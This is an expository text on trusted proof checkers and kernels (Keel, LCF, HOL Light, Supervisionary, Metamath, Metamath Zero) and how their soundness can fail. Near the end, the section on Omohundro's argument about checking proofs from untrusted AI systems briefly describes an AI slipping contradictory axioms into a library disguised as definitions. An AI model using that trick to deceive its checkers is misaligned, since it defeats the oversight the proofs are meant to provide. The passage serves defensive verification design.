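An earlier project, BCF, uses an SMT solver outside the Linux kernel to prove properties that the kernel's verifier cannot. The verifier produces a formula that describes a violation, and the solver proves that no values satisfy it. The solver then sends the proof to a checker inside the kernel, which confirms it. In this example, the violation is writing past the end of the available space, and the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

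BCF's checker was about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it when they tried to describe it formally. It left some kinds of proof step unchecked. It also used a rule for comparing products that is correct for ordinary integers but not for the computer's fixed-size numbers. With 8 bits, 64 × 2 becomes −128, and from this the rule derives a contradiction. Cai and colleagues used this bug to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for any formula. The checker was therefore unsound, even though the solver was rightly kept outside the trusted base.

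Keel replaces that checker and comes with proofs in Lean of three properties:

- It accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula.
- Its C code never performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it reserves.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to B, the combined size of the certificate and the formula in bytes.

The third property prevents attackers from blocking the machine with a small certificate that takes hours to check. Keel starts with two budgets, one for work and one for memory, each at most a fixed multiple of B plus a constant. Before any operation whose use of work or memory depends on the input, Keel deducts the amount needed, and it rejects the certificate if too little is left. If W(B) is the work budget and R is the largest number of basic steps that one unit of work can cover, the running time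 is at most R × W(B), plus a constant. The proof of this bound does not depend on how well Keel's data structures perform, because the budget limits even the worst case. A valid certificate could run out of budget, but none of the 1,891 in the researchers' tests did.

Keel is about 6,600 lines of C, longer than the checker it replaces, but users do not have to trust those lines because the proofs cover them. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, including 52,398 lines that connect the C code to a simpler checker written in Lean. The AI tools are not in the trusted base either, because Lean checked every proof.

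Cai and colleagues list what must still be trusted: the definitions of computer arithmetic and of the fragment of C they use, the description of the Linux functions that Keel calls, a 268-line program that prints the C code, the C compiler, and the eBPF verifier. Lean's kernel and axioms belong on the list too, because a fault in them could have let through a false theorem about Keel. The eBPF verifier must be trusted because it writes the formula. If the formula describes the wrong violation, Keel can correctly accept a proof that has no bearing on whether the program is safe.

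## How does the LCF design protect theorems without storing proofs?

A proof assistant can check each step of a proof as the prover carries it out, and then keep only the theorem. The computer scientist Robin Milner developed this design, now called the LCF architecture, in the 1970s because his computer had too little memory to hold whole proofs.

### Edinburgh LCF

Milner wrote his first proof checker at Stanford in 1972 for Dana Scott's Logic for Computable Functions (LCF). It stored every proof as a data structure. According to *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015), the laboratory's computer had about 1 MB of memory, and large proofs could fill it. Users also could not add their own proof commands and had to trust that the existing ones were correct.

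Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and built a successor that solved both problems. It discarded the steps of a proof after performing them, which Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones. Without the steps, the system needed another way to distinguish a theorem from a formula that somebody had merely typed in, so Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, whose type system makes this distinction.

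ML has abstract types, which outside code can use only through a fixed set of functions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) gives the example of a dictionary, which does not need a record of the operations that produced it, and points out that a theorem likewise does not need a record of its proof. In Edinburgh LCF, theorems had an abstract type, and the only functions that could create a theorem were the axioms and inference rules of the logic.

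### A miniature kernel

The following signature, in the style of ML, lists everything that a very small kernel offers to outside code:

```
type thm
val assume    : formula -> thm
val mp        : thm -> thm -> thm
val disch     : formula -> thm -> thm
val statement : thm -> formula list * formula
```

The first line announces a type of theorems, `thm`, without revealing how the kernel represents them. The next three lines are inference rules. If Γ ⊢ B means that B follows from the assumptions Γ, the rules are:

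| Rule | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` | a formula A | A ⊢ A |
| `mp` (modus ponens) | Γ ⊢ A → B and Δ ⊢ A | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ B |
| `disch` (discharge) | a formula A and Γ ⊢ B | Γ − {A} ⊢ A → B |

The last function, `statement`, lets outside code read a theorem but not change it. Inside the kernel, a theorem is simply a list of assumptions with a conclusion, and modus ponens takes a few lines:

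```
type thm = Thm of formula list * formula

let mp (Thm (g, p)) (Thm (d, a)) =
  match p with
  | Implies (a', b) when a' = a -> Thm (union g d, b)
  | _ -> failwith "mp"
```

The function creates a new theorem only if its first input is an implication whose left half equals the conclusion of its second input. Otherwise it stops with an error.

In the braking example, let A be "the obstacle is within the braking distance", B "the network's score is above zero" and C "the network outputs 'brake'". Suppose an engineer has already proved `th1`, which states ⊢ A → B, and `th2`, which states ⊢ B → C. Four calls to the kernel produce a theorem that connects A with C:

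```
let t1 = assume a      (* A ⊢ A   *)
let t2 = mp th1 t1     (* A ⊢ B   *)
let t3 = mp th2 t2     (* A ⊢ C   *)
let t4 = disch a t3    (* ⊢ A → C *)
```

The computer can then discard `t1`, `t2` and `t3`. The engineer can put the four lines into a function and use it as if it were another rule. If the function contains a mistake, such as applying `th2` directly to `t1`, the kernel compares B with A and creates no theorem because they differ.

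Now suppose someone tries to skip the proof:

```
let fake : thm = Thm ([], car_always_stops)
```

The name `Thm` has no meaning outside the kernel, so the type checker rejects the line before the program runs. Without the label, the pair `([], car_always_stops)` is a legitimate value, but its type is "list of formulas and formula", and the kernel's rules accept only values of type `thm`. Gordon notes that Edinburgh LCF used such pairs to represent goals, the statements a user still hoped to prove. A goal and a theorem could therefore contain the same data and differ only in type.

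Every theorem in the system comes from a rule, applied to theorems that themselves came from rules. If each rule is sound, no sequence of calls can produce a false theorem. Arthan, in *On Formal Specification of a Proof Tool*, turned this argument into a formal requirement in 1991, for a proof assistant that the British company ICL wanted to sell to industry. Leaving out the details, it states that for every operation that takes the system from state s to state s′:

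if theorems(s) ⊆ consequences(axioms(s)), then theorems(s′) ⊆ consequences(axioms(s′)).

Arthan deliberately required only that it be impossible to prove "false" with the tool, not that the tool do everything its users want. Proving full correctness would have been far more work.

Most users work backwards from a goal, using programs that Milner called tactics. A tactic splits a goal into subgoals and also returns a function that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For the goal A → C, one tactic returns the subgoal "prove C, assuming A" and a function that applies `disch`. Tactics lie outside the kernel. Milner pointed out that users could freely write even invalid tactics, because the functions these tactics return still have to call the kernel's rules.

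### HOL Light

HOL Light, which John Harrison developed from earlier LCF-style systems, has one of the smallest kernels in practical use. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) reports that the kernel is about 400 lines of the programming language OCaml, a descendant of ML, and that only seven of those lines define the data types for types, terms and theorems.

The logic, called higher-order logic or HOL, starts with a single basic notion, equality. (A second constant serves only to state one of the axioms.) It has two basic types, truth values and "individuals", and a type of functions between any two types. Harrison, in *HOL Light*, lists ten rules:

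| Rule | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | a term t | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s(u) = t(v) |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t, where Γ says nothing about x | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| BETA | a term (λx. t) x | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | a formula p | p ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p = q |
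| INST | a theorem with variables | the theorem with terms in their place |
| INST_TYPE | a theorem with type variables | the theorem with types in their place |

Three axioms complete the logic. One states that a function t equals λx. t x, another that we can choose an object with a given property if one exists, and the last that there are infinitely many individuals. The kernel also has two rules for definitions, one to introduce a new constant and one to introduce a new type. This list is slightly longer than necessary because TRANS follows from the other rules, as Hurd (2011) observed in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*.

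The table does not contain the rule that s = t implies t = s. A program outside the kernel derives it:

1. REFL gives ⊢ (=) = (=), because equality is itself a function.
2. MK_COMB combines this with ⊢ s = t to give ⊢ (=) s = (=) t.
3. REFL gives ⊢ s = s, and MK_COMB combines it with line 2 to give ⊢ (s = s) = (t = s).
4. EQ_MP takes line 3 and ⊢ s = s and returns ⊢ t = s.

Modus ponens is also not a primitive rule, because HOL Light defines "p implies q" as (p ∧ q) = p. Given that equation and p, a program reverses the equation, applies EQ_MP to obtain p ∧ q, and extracts q. HOL Light defines "and" in terms of equality too.

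Users rarely see these steps. Harrison's procedure for inequalities between real numbers proves in one command that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. The procedure is several dozen pages of code, none of it trusted. A bug in that code would normally cause an error message, but it could also produce a true theorem other than the one the user asked for, so the user still has to compare the result with the request.

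### Trust in the host language

The 400 lines are only part of the trusted base. It also includes the type checker of the host language, here OCaml, because the type checker prevents theorems from being forged. The compiler and the runtime, which manages the program's memory, must be trusted too. The prover and the kernel run as one program in the same memory, and only the rules of the language separate them.

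Most practical languages give programmers some way around those rules. OCaml used to let programs change the characters of an existing string, and HOL Light stores the names of constants, such as T for "true" and F for "false", as strings. *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) notes that a user could therefore replace T with F in HOL Light without applying any rule of logic. OCaml has since made strings immutable by default.

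A mailing-list message from Schmalz lists further weaknesses. OCaml's `Obj.magic` function makes the type checker treat a value as any type the programmer chooses, including `thm`. Some systems load theorems from disk as bare statements, so anyone who can edit the file can add one. In others, user code can overwrite important values such as the list of axioms. Nobody is likely to do any of this by accident, and a reviewer can search a proof script for `Obj.magic`. These loopholes matter mainly when the person or program writing the proof might cheat.

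Proving the kernel's functions correct is not enough either. When Myreen, Owens and Kumar were verifying an implementation of HOL Light, they first produced verified versions of all the kernel functions. They still had to prove that ML's module system, which hides the kernel's data from other code, really protects it. That work led to Candle, a clone of HOL Light whose soundness proof covers the whole system down to the machine code, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*.

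### Supervisionary

Operating systems protect their kernels using the processor rather than a programming language. The processor gives each program its own memory, and a program that needs something from the kernel has to make a system call, a request that transfers control to the kernel. Mulligan's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* describes Supervisionary, a proof-assistant kernel built this way for a logic very close to HOL Light's.

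The prover runs inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, and cannot reach the kernel's memory. The kernel stores types, terms and theorems in private tables, and the prover refers to each entry by a number called a handle. For instance, to prove "not p", the prover passes the kernel the handle of p and the handle of a theorem that derives "false" from p and some other assumptions Γ. The kernel checks both entries, adds Γ ⊢ ¬p to its table of theorems, and returns a new handle.

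A dishonest prover can make up a number, but the call returns an error unless that number belongs to a theorem the kernel has already proved. The kernel never changes an existing entry, so the trick with the letters T and F doesn't work here. The barrier doesn't depend on a type system, so people can write provers in any language that compiles to the virtual machine's instructions.

Supervisionary's kernel has about 6,600 lines of Rust, compared with about 3,100 lines of ML for Isabelle's. Mulligan attributes the difference largely to Supervisionary's separate rules for "and", "or", "not" and the other logical words, which HOL Light derives from equality. The virtual machine is also part of the trusted base. It currently interprets programs one instruction at a time, making them orders of magnitude slower than machine code. A faster virtual machine would add a sophisticated compiler to the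 kernel.

Users also have to trust the library that provers normally use to make system calls. Mulligan points out that a malicious version could keep its own list of "theorems" without ever calling the kernel to check them. A user who wants to be sure that the kernel accepted a theorem has to read it from the kernel's table.

### Should a proof assistant store its proofs?

In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a bug. The incident revived an old dispute between users of LCF-style systems and users of systems that store proofs. Lawrence Paulson and Leonardo de Moura published opposing accounts within days of each other. Paulson developed a successor to Edinburgh LCF and later created Isabelle, and de Moura is Lean's chief architect.

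Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, calls stored proofs dead weight. Abstract types have protected kernels for half a century without them. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and doubts that the spare would work when needed. In a 2022 post, he complained that proofs had grown as fast as computer memory, and preferred to use his machine's 32 GB to run six proof-search programs at once.

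In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) argues that a stored proof allows the kernel to ignore where the proof came from. He rejects a proposal to keep out bad proofs by restricting what Lean users can program. The part of Lean that builds proofs is untrusted by design, he says, so soundness cannot depend on its refusal to build a bad one. An attacker could also bypass the restrictions by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering its memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process, and de Moura considers this separation one of the main advantages of storing proofs. Separately written programs, such as the Rust-based Lean checker nanoda, can check the same file too.

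De Moura mixes two benefits in his case for storing proofs. One is isolating the kernel from the prover, and the other is being able to check a proof later, on a different machine and with a different program. Only the second requires some record of the proof, since Supervisionary isolates the kernel without storing any proofs.

An LCF-style system can keep the user's script as its record instead of a complete proof, and anyone can rerun that script on another kernel. Slind, in *The HOL-4 Trust Story*, reports that HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, comes with two different implementations of its terms, and that each can rebuild the whole system. But running a script means running all the proof-search code in it. Suppose a supplier sends a car maker a HOL Light script that proves something about the braking network. The car maker has to run the supplier's program next to its own kernel and rely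 on OCaml to keep them apart, whereas it would only have to read data if the supplier sent a stored proof.

An LCF kernel can also write out its proofs when somebody wants them. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, argues that such a system in a sense already satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, except that each proof exists only for a moment and the kernel checks it as it appears. Making the kernel record each step is straightforward, and Isabelle/HOL can check the logs that HOL Light produces this way. Paulson's memory argument is therefore a good reason to discard proofs by default, but a weaker reason to discard the few that a customer or regulator will want to check.

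### Should the kernel contain features that programs could derive?

Paulson also objects to what kernels contain. The Lean bug was in the code for nested inductive types, such as a type of trees that each contain a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles these definitions directly. Several soundness bugs in Rocq came from the kernel's treatment of recursive functions, which call themselves. Paulson points out that in HOL, programs outside the kernel construct both features from the basic axioms. He borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil".

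For example, a program for HOL defines the set of even numbers, E, as the intersection of all sets that satisfy two rules: 0 is in the set, and if n is in the set, so is n + 2. From this definition, the program proves that E satisfies both rules. It also proves that E is a subset of every set that satisfies them, which is the principle of induction for E. The kernel checks only an ordinary definition and ordinary proofs, so it doesn't have to accept the rules or the induction principle as axioms.

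If a kernel accepted the equation f(n) = f(n) + 1 as a definition of f, users could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove 0 = 1. A kernel that handles recursion directly therefore needs code to recognise and reject such equations, and a mistake in that code can make the kernel unsound. In HOL, a program must first prove that some function satisfies the equation, by showing that each call leads only to calls on smaller inputs, in a suitable sense of "smaller". No such proof exists for f, so even a buggy program cannot make the kernel accept the equation.

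Paulson compares all this work to breaking rocks and says he can see why developers avoid it. Edinburgh LCF introduced data types by asserting new axioms. Gordon credits Tom Melham with the program that derived data types in HOL, and Konrad Slind with one for general recursive functions.

Derivation also leaves the rules for definitions in the kernel, and one of these rules was wrong in early versions of HOL. Users could define a constant c as a formula about an unspecified type, such as "all members of this type are equal". The formula is true for a type with one member and false for the type of truth values, so c equalled both "true" and "false". Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones noticed the problem independently. The developers added a condition to the rule, and Andrew Pitts proved informally that the corrected rules were safe.

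De Moura does not address this argument in his post. He describes the Lean bug as a missing check in the implementation and says the underlying theory is sound. That is compatible with Paulson's point that code outside the kernel can omit a check without making false theorems provable. Paulson has the better argument on the narrow question of how much code can break soundness.

The two disagreements are separate, though Lean and HOL Light differ on both. Miller (2026), in *Proof Theory and Dependent Type Theory*, explains part of the reason. Dependent type theory, the family of logics behind Lean and Rocq, usually settles at once which logic a system uses and what counts as a proof in it. Developers who choose it for its proofs get its logic as well. But other combinations exist:

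| | Features derived outside the kernel | Features built into the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs stored | HOL Light, when it records its proofs | Lean and Rocq: data types and recursion |
| Proofs not stored | HOL Light in normal use | Edinburgh LCF: a program for simplifying formulas; Candle: fast computation |

Even an LCF-style system might have reason to add to its kernel. If Candle's kernel has no built-in arithmetic, a program has to expand every calculation into applications of the ten rules. In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, Abrahamsson and Myreen therefore added a kernel function that computes results directly, and extended Candle's soundness proof to cover it.

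Deriving features instead of building them into the kernel makes the kernel smaller but the proofs longer. The extra length matters little if the system discards each step, but a great deal if it stores them all. Miller suggests a compromise in which the stored proof omits some details, such as which assumption justifies a step, and the checker searches for them. This saves space but puts search code back into the trusted part of the system.

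## How small can a practical proof checker be?

A proof checker does not need any built-in logic. Norman Megill developed Metamath, a language for formal proofs, on this principle in 1990. As in Automath, the axioms are entries in a library file, and so are rules such as modus ponens. A Metamath checker applies them with a single operation, replacing variables with expressions, under a condition that keeps certain variables distinct. According to the Metamath website, the exact definition of the language is about four pages long.

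### One step of a Metamath proof

A Metamath statement is a string of symbols separated by spaces. The first symbol gives its kind: `wff` means that what follows is a grammatical formula, and `|-` means that it has a proof. The rule of modus ponens, `mp`, has two variables, two hypotheses and a conclusion:

```
variables     wff p      wff q
hypotheses    |- p       |- ( p -> q )
conclusion    |- q
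```

A proof is a list of names like `mp`. The checker goes through the list with a stack, a pile of statements that it changes only at the top. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, d is the distance to the obstacle and s is the network's score. Earlier steps have left four entries on the stack:

```
4    |- ( d < 29 -> s > 0 )
3    |- d < 29
2    wff s > 0
1    wff d < 29
```

The next name in the proof is `mp`. The source code of a well-known Python checker, posted as Levien (2019), *raph leviens mmverify metamath python proof checker*, handles it as follows:

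1. The rule has two variables and two hypotheses, so the checker takes the top four entries.
2. Entries 1 and 2 begin with `wff`, as the variables require. The checker will therefore replace p with `d < 29` and q with `s > 0`.
3. It makes these replacements in the two hypotheses and compares the results with entries 3 and 4. They match symbol for symbol.
4. It makes the same replacements in the conclusion, removes the four entries and puts `|- s > 0` on the stack.

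A difference of one symbol in step 3 would make the checker reject the proof. At the end, the stack must hold exactly one entry, the statement being proved. Later proofs can then use the new theorem as they use `mp`, without repeating its proof.

The checker tests the condition on variables between steps 2 and 3. One axiom, for example, is that p implies "for every x, p", which is correct only if p does not mention x. Without the condition, someone could replace p with "v = 20" and x with v, and prove that if the car's speed is 20, every speed is 20. The axiom therefore declares x and p distinct, and the checker rejects any replacement that gives them a variable in common. The rule `mp` has no such condition.

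### The shortest checkers

Raph Levien wrote the Python checker in 2002 and reported that it was 300 lines long. The project behind Eqthy, a small language for proofs about equations, lists the same program at 360 lines. In 2013 a contributor added support for compressed proofs and for libraries split across several files.

Metamath's main library contains over 40,000 proofs, all starting from the axioms of set theory. In 2019, when the library was smaller, Megill's original program took about 8 seconds to check it, and the fastest checker took less than one, according to *Metamath Zero*. Because the language is simple, many people have written checkers for it. The project routinely runs five of them, each written in a different programming language, on the main library.

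Checkers can be shorter still if they do less. The core of Eqthy's checker is under 200 lines of Python, but Eqthy only handles equations. In an online discussion, *Simplest theorem prover*, Mario Carneiro pointed to a Metamath checker in the form of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of instructions. The machine searches through all proofs in set theory for a contradiction. It has only 1,919 states, but reading its table would be a poor way to gain confidence in a proof.

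A short program can also be wrong. Goertzel (2025), *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily*, describes how an AI coding tool produced a Metamath checker in 40 to 60 minutes. The checker passed the existing tests, but Matthew House read the code and found a long list of omissions that those tests did not cover (Goertzel 2026, *AI-written Metamath verifier take II*). Goertzel then had AI tools go through the language's four-page specification claim by claim, which produced most of about 70 new tests.

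### What the checkers leave out

Metamath treats definitions as axioms, so the earlier example f(n) = f(n) + 1 could enter a library as easily as a harmless definition, and a checker would then accept a proof of 0 = 1. Nearly all definitions in the main library follow a safe pattern, in which a new symbol stands for an expression made of older ones. A separate program, the definition checker, confirms that they follow it. nLab, an online reference work for mathematics, describes the definition checker's rules as more complicated than substitution and suitable only for libraries similar to the main one. Of the 17 Metamath checkers Carneiro counted, only mmj2 included this test. Anyone who relies on the main library therefore has to trust a 300-line checker and also either trust mmj2's test or read the definitions.

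The checkers also compare strings without working out their grammar. Carneiro's 2022 thesis, also called *Metamath Zero*, shows how this can lead to a contradiction. Let F be a false statement, and suppose that a library writes implications without parentheses. It has modus ponens and the axiom `p -> q -> p`, which is meant as "p implies (q implies p)". The proof has three steps:

1. Replacing p with `F` and q with `F -> F` in the axiom gives `F -> F -> F -> F`. In the intended reading, this is "F implies ((F implies F) implies F)", which is true because a false statement implies everything.
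2. Replacing both variables with `F` gives `F -> F -> F`, which is also true.
3. Modus ponens, with `F -> F -> F` for p and `F` for q, needs line 2 and the string `F -> F -> F -> F`. Line 1 is that string, so the checker concludes `F`.

In step 3 the long string means "(F implies (F implies F)) implies F", which is false. The checker cannot detect the change of meaning because the symbols are the same. The main library uses parentheses to avoid the problem, and Carneiro confirmed that its grammar is unambiguous. But no program can decide whether every possible grammar is unambiguous, and Metamath checkers do not try to.

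People who read theorems on the project's web pages also depend on the software that turns the library's symbols into ordinary notation.

### Metamath Zero

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to close these gaps without losing Metamath's speed. Its checker stores formulas as trees, so the two readings above are different objects. It also has a separate category for definitions and checks that each one only abbreviates an existing expression.

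The main change is to split the library in two. A specification file, which people read, contains axioms, definitions and the statements of theorems. A proof file, which only the checker reads, contains the proofs. The following specification asks for a proof that every statement implies itself:

```
delimiter $ ( $ $ ) $;
provable sort wff;
term implies (p q: wff): wff;
infixr implies: $->$ prec 25;

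axiom keep (p q: wff): $ p -> q -> p $;
axiom share (p q r: wff):
  $ (p -> q -> r) -> (p -> q) -> p -> r $;
axiom mp (p q: wff): $ p -> q $ > $ p $ > $ q $;

theorem self (p: wff): $ p -> p $;
```

The first four lines set up the notation, and the next three entries are the axioms. The last line states the theorem without proof. The proof file can add definitions and intermediate theorems but no axioms, so the proof cannot depend on assumptions that readers have not seen.

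This arrangement saves a lot of reading. A specification of Fermat's Last Theorem has to define whole numbers and powers, but not the advanced mathematics in the proof. Carneiro estimated that removing the theorems from Metamath's main library and keeping the definitions would cut its formal content by more than 99%.

The proof file is a list of instructions that the checker carries out once, in order. It spells out every substitution, so the checker never has to search. It also has the checker build each expression only once and refer back to it by number. The checker can then compare two expressions by checking whether they are at the same memory address, which takes the same time however long they are. If the file builds an expression twice, the checker may treat the two copies as different and reject a correct proof.

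Applying a theorem also requires reading its statement, so checking a proof of length n takes time at most proportional to m × n, where m is the length of the longest theorem statement in the proof. Statements are normally short, so the time grows roughly in proportion to n. Carneiro translated Metamath's main library, which then had about 34,000 proofs, and checked the result in about 0.2 seconds. He called it unfair to compare this time with Metamath's, because the translation had rearranged the proofs to make them faster to check.

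### The unfinished correctness proof

Carneiro also wants to prove in Metamath Zero that a checker for the language is correct, down to the bytes that an x86 processor executes, so that users would not have to trust a compiler. He stopped at machine code because most chip designs are secret and a proof about one chip's circuits would apply only to that chip.

The file *verifier.mm0* states the goal in 29 lines. It asserts that there is a program such that, if the program reads an entire specification file and finishes without reporting an error, every theorem in the file follows from the axioms. A reader also has to understand two other files to know what the goal means, one describing Metamath Zero and one describing the processor. The processor file covers about 89 of roughly 1,500 x86 instructions and, like Appel's description of the Sparc processor, treats any other instruction as an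 error.

Carneiro had finished both descriptions by 2019, according to his slides for *x86 verification from scratch*. In his 2022 thesis, he reported that the proof itself was incomplete and that its file contained mostly exploratory work. In July 2026 the project's page, *Metamath Zero*, still described the proof as future work. For now, confidence in the checker rests on reading it, testing it and comparing it with other checkers.

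*Carnap Ten Years Later* (Leach-Krouse, 2026) presents one of those others, mm0-zig, as part of a redesign of Carnap, a website used to teach logic to over 45,000 students. The old site checked proofs in the student's browser and recorded the result without checking it again. In the new design, the browser produces a Metamath Zero proof file that the server can check. Supporting another textbook's logic then requires a new list of axioms but no new trusted code.

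### Comparing kernel sizes

| Checker | Language | Lines | What the count includes | What else users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levien's checker for Metamath | Python | 300 to 360 | The whole checker, including the code that reads the library | Python; the library's axioms, definitions and grammar |
| mm0-zig for Metamath Zero | Zig | About 4,500 | The whole checker | The Zig compiler; the operating system; the specification file |
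| HOL Light's kernel | OCaml | About 400 | Types, terms, theorems, and the rules for inference and definitions | OCaml; the code that reads and displays formulas; three axioms |
| Lean's kernel | C++ | No comparable count | Would include built-in data types and recursion | The C++ compiler; the code that displays statements; the axioms |
| Rocq's kernel | OCaml | No comparable count | Would include built-in data types and recursion | OCaml; the code that displays statements; any axioms |

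These figures do not show that Metamath Zero needs more than ten times as much trust as Metamath. Levien's program gets its text handling, tables and memory management from Python, itself a large program. Carneiro's original checker in C, the model for mm0-zig, can run without the usual C libraries, so it has to do more of this work itself.

Metamath Zero's checker also does work that Levien's leaves to other tools or to readers, such as checking definitions. The documentation of *mm0-c*, Carneiro's C version, describes a setting that removes the code for reading the specification file. The smaller program can still confirm that a proof file is correct, but the file might prove something trivial instead of the intended theorem.

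HOL Light's 400 lines include a logic, whereas a Metamath user must also count the axioms in the library. But HOL Light's kernel relies on OCaml to protect it from the prover, while the two Metamath checkers run as separate programs. In his thesis, Carneiro judged Lean's and Rocq's kernels so complex that a verified checker for either system was nearly impossible. Since then, parts of *Lean4Lean*, a second checker for Lean, have been proved correct.

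A fairer comparison would count everything a sceptic has to read or trust to believe a given theorem, including the axioms and definitions. Levien's 300 lines are a small part of that total.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that people can safely use proofs from AI systems they do not trust, because they can check a proof without trusting its author. His example is a 350-line Python program that checks Metamath's 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. People have to make sure that this program is correct, but they do not have to trust any AI. They can require AI systems to supply proofs with their software and designs. Omohundro would use such proofs to control access to dangerous technology, such as machines that synthesise DNA. He would begin with machine-checkable versions of the safety rules that people already follow.

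The faster Metamath checkers could plausibly finish in a few seconds, but one written in Python probably could not. *A Metamath proof verifier in Zig*, a project started partly to get a faster checker, calls Python "way too slow". The principle is sound regardless of speed.

The 350 lines are not enough protection if the AI also supplies the library. It could add two contradictory axioms, call them definitions, and prove anything. The people receiving the proof therefore have to fix the axioms and the theorem's statement in advance, which they can do in Metamath Zero's specification file. Carneiro describes a competition in which the organisers publish a specification of Fermat's Last Theorem and accept proof files from anyone, including huge ones produced by machine learning and ones submitted in bad faith.

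The argument does not cover the choice of specification. One participant in the discussion with Omohundro agreed that a checker removes the need to trust an AI once there is a specification, but expected to need an AI to write the right one. Omohundro says that people still have to work out which technologies need protection and which actions are safe. In the braking example, a car maker could accept a network and its proof from an AI it distrusts, provided its own engineers wrote the world model and the formula for stopping in time. If the AI wrote those as well, the engineers would have to examine them as carefully as if they had no proof.

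## What happens to a small checker when proofs become very large?

Levien's checker and HOL Light's kernel are small because they apply only elementary rules. With only these rules, even a sum that a pocket calculator does instantly can need a long proof. Developers can shorten these proofs by adding kernel code that computes results directly, but users then have to trust that code as well.

### One multiplication, three ways

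Suppose a proof needs the fact that 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000. In the definition of whole numbers that Lean and Rocq use, a number is either 0 or the successor S(n) of another number n. The number 3 is therefore S(S(S(0))), which is a form of unary notation. Two rules define addition and two define multiplication:

- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)
- a × 0 = 0
- a × S(b) = (a × b) + a

The kernel applies the last rule 1,000 times. Each time, the rule leaves an addition of 1,000, which takes 1,001 steps. Including one use of the third rule, the product takes 1,002,001 steps. The kernel then compares the result with the right-hand side, a million copies of S, which brings the total to about two million steps. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* points out that multiplication takes quadratic time in this model. If both factors are ten times as large, the calculation takes a hundred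 times as long.

In binary notation, every number except 0 has the form 2n or 2n + 1 for a smaller number n. Two theorems are then enough to multiply:

- 2a × b = 2(a × b)
- (2a + 1) × b = 2(a × b) + b

Someone proves the theorems once from the unary rules. Ten uses of them then reduce the first factor from 1,000 to 0, through 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. Six of these numbers are odd, and each odd number requires adding 1,000 digit by digit. With the final comparison of 20 digits, the whole calculation takes about 100 steps. In HOL Light, each step takes several applications of the ten basic rules.

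A kernel with built-in arithmetic passes both factors to a library, which multiplies them, and compares the result with 1,000,000.

| Method | Steps | What users must trust besides the basic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | About 2,000,000 | Nothing |
| Binary | About 100 | Nothing, because the kernel has checked the two theorems |
| Built-in arithmetic | 2 | The library and the kernel code that calls it |

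Binary notation makes the check about 20,000 times shorter and requires no additional trust. Built-in arithmetic makes it another 50 times shorter but enlarges the trusted base.

### Hints from the producer

The program that produces a proof can do searching that the checker would otherwise have to do. Suppose a proof needs the fact that x² − 4x + 5 is positive for every x. If the producer supplies the expression (x − 2)² + 1, the checker only has to multiply it out and apply the theorem that squares are never negative. A wrong expression only makes the check fail, and the checker can be smaller because it needs no search code.

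Very large proofs need a lot of storage. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has only one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours proves it. It is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825, but a proof of that has to rule out all 2^7825 colourings. The solver ran for about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof took up almost 200 terabytes.

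A short program can check such a proof, but few people can store it. The three researchers therefore published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof with a solver. The recipient can produce the proof one case at a time and delete each part after checking it. The recipient still doesn't have to trust the solver, provided they also check that the cases cover every colouring. The proof format left some searching to the checker. Later formats such as LRAT avoid this searching by adding more hints.

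### Proof by reflection

Proof by reflection replaces a long proof with a calculation. Engineers write an algorithm as a function inside the logic and prove once that its answers are correct. The kernel then runs the function instead of checking a separate proof for every case.

Suppose the car's sensors report speeds from 0 to 25 metres per second and distances from 0 to 50 metres, both in steps of 0.1. The network can then receive 251 × 501 = 125,751 different inputs, and about 39,000 of them are within the braking distance. Instead of proving 39,000 separate facts, the engineers define a function `ok` that runs a network with weights w on each of these inputs and returns "true" if the output is always "brake". They then prove a theorem:

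for all w, if ok(w) = true, then the network with weights w outputs "brake" for every input within the braking distance.

The proof for a particular network consists of this theorem, the weights, and the claim that `ok(w) = true`, which the kernel checks by running `ok`. After retraining, the engineers only have to replace the weights. They don't have to trust `ok`, because the theorem would be false if `ok` skipped an input.

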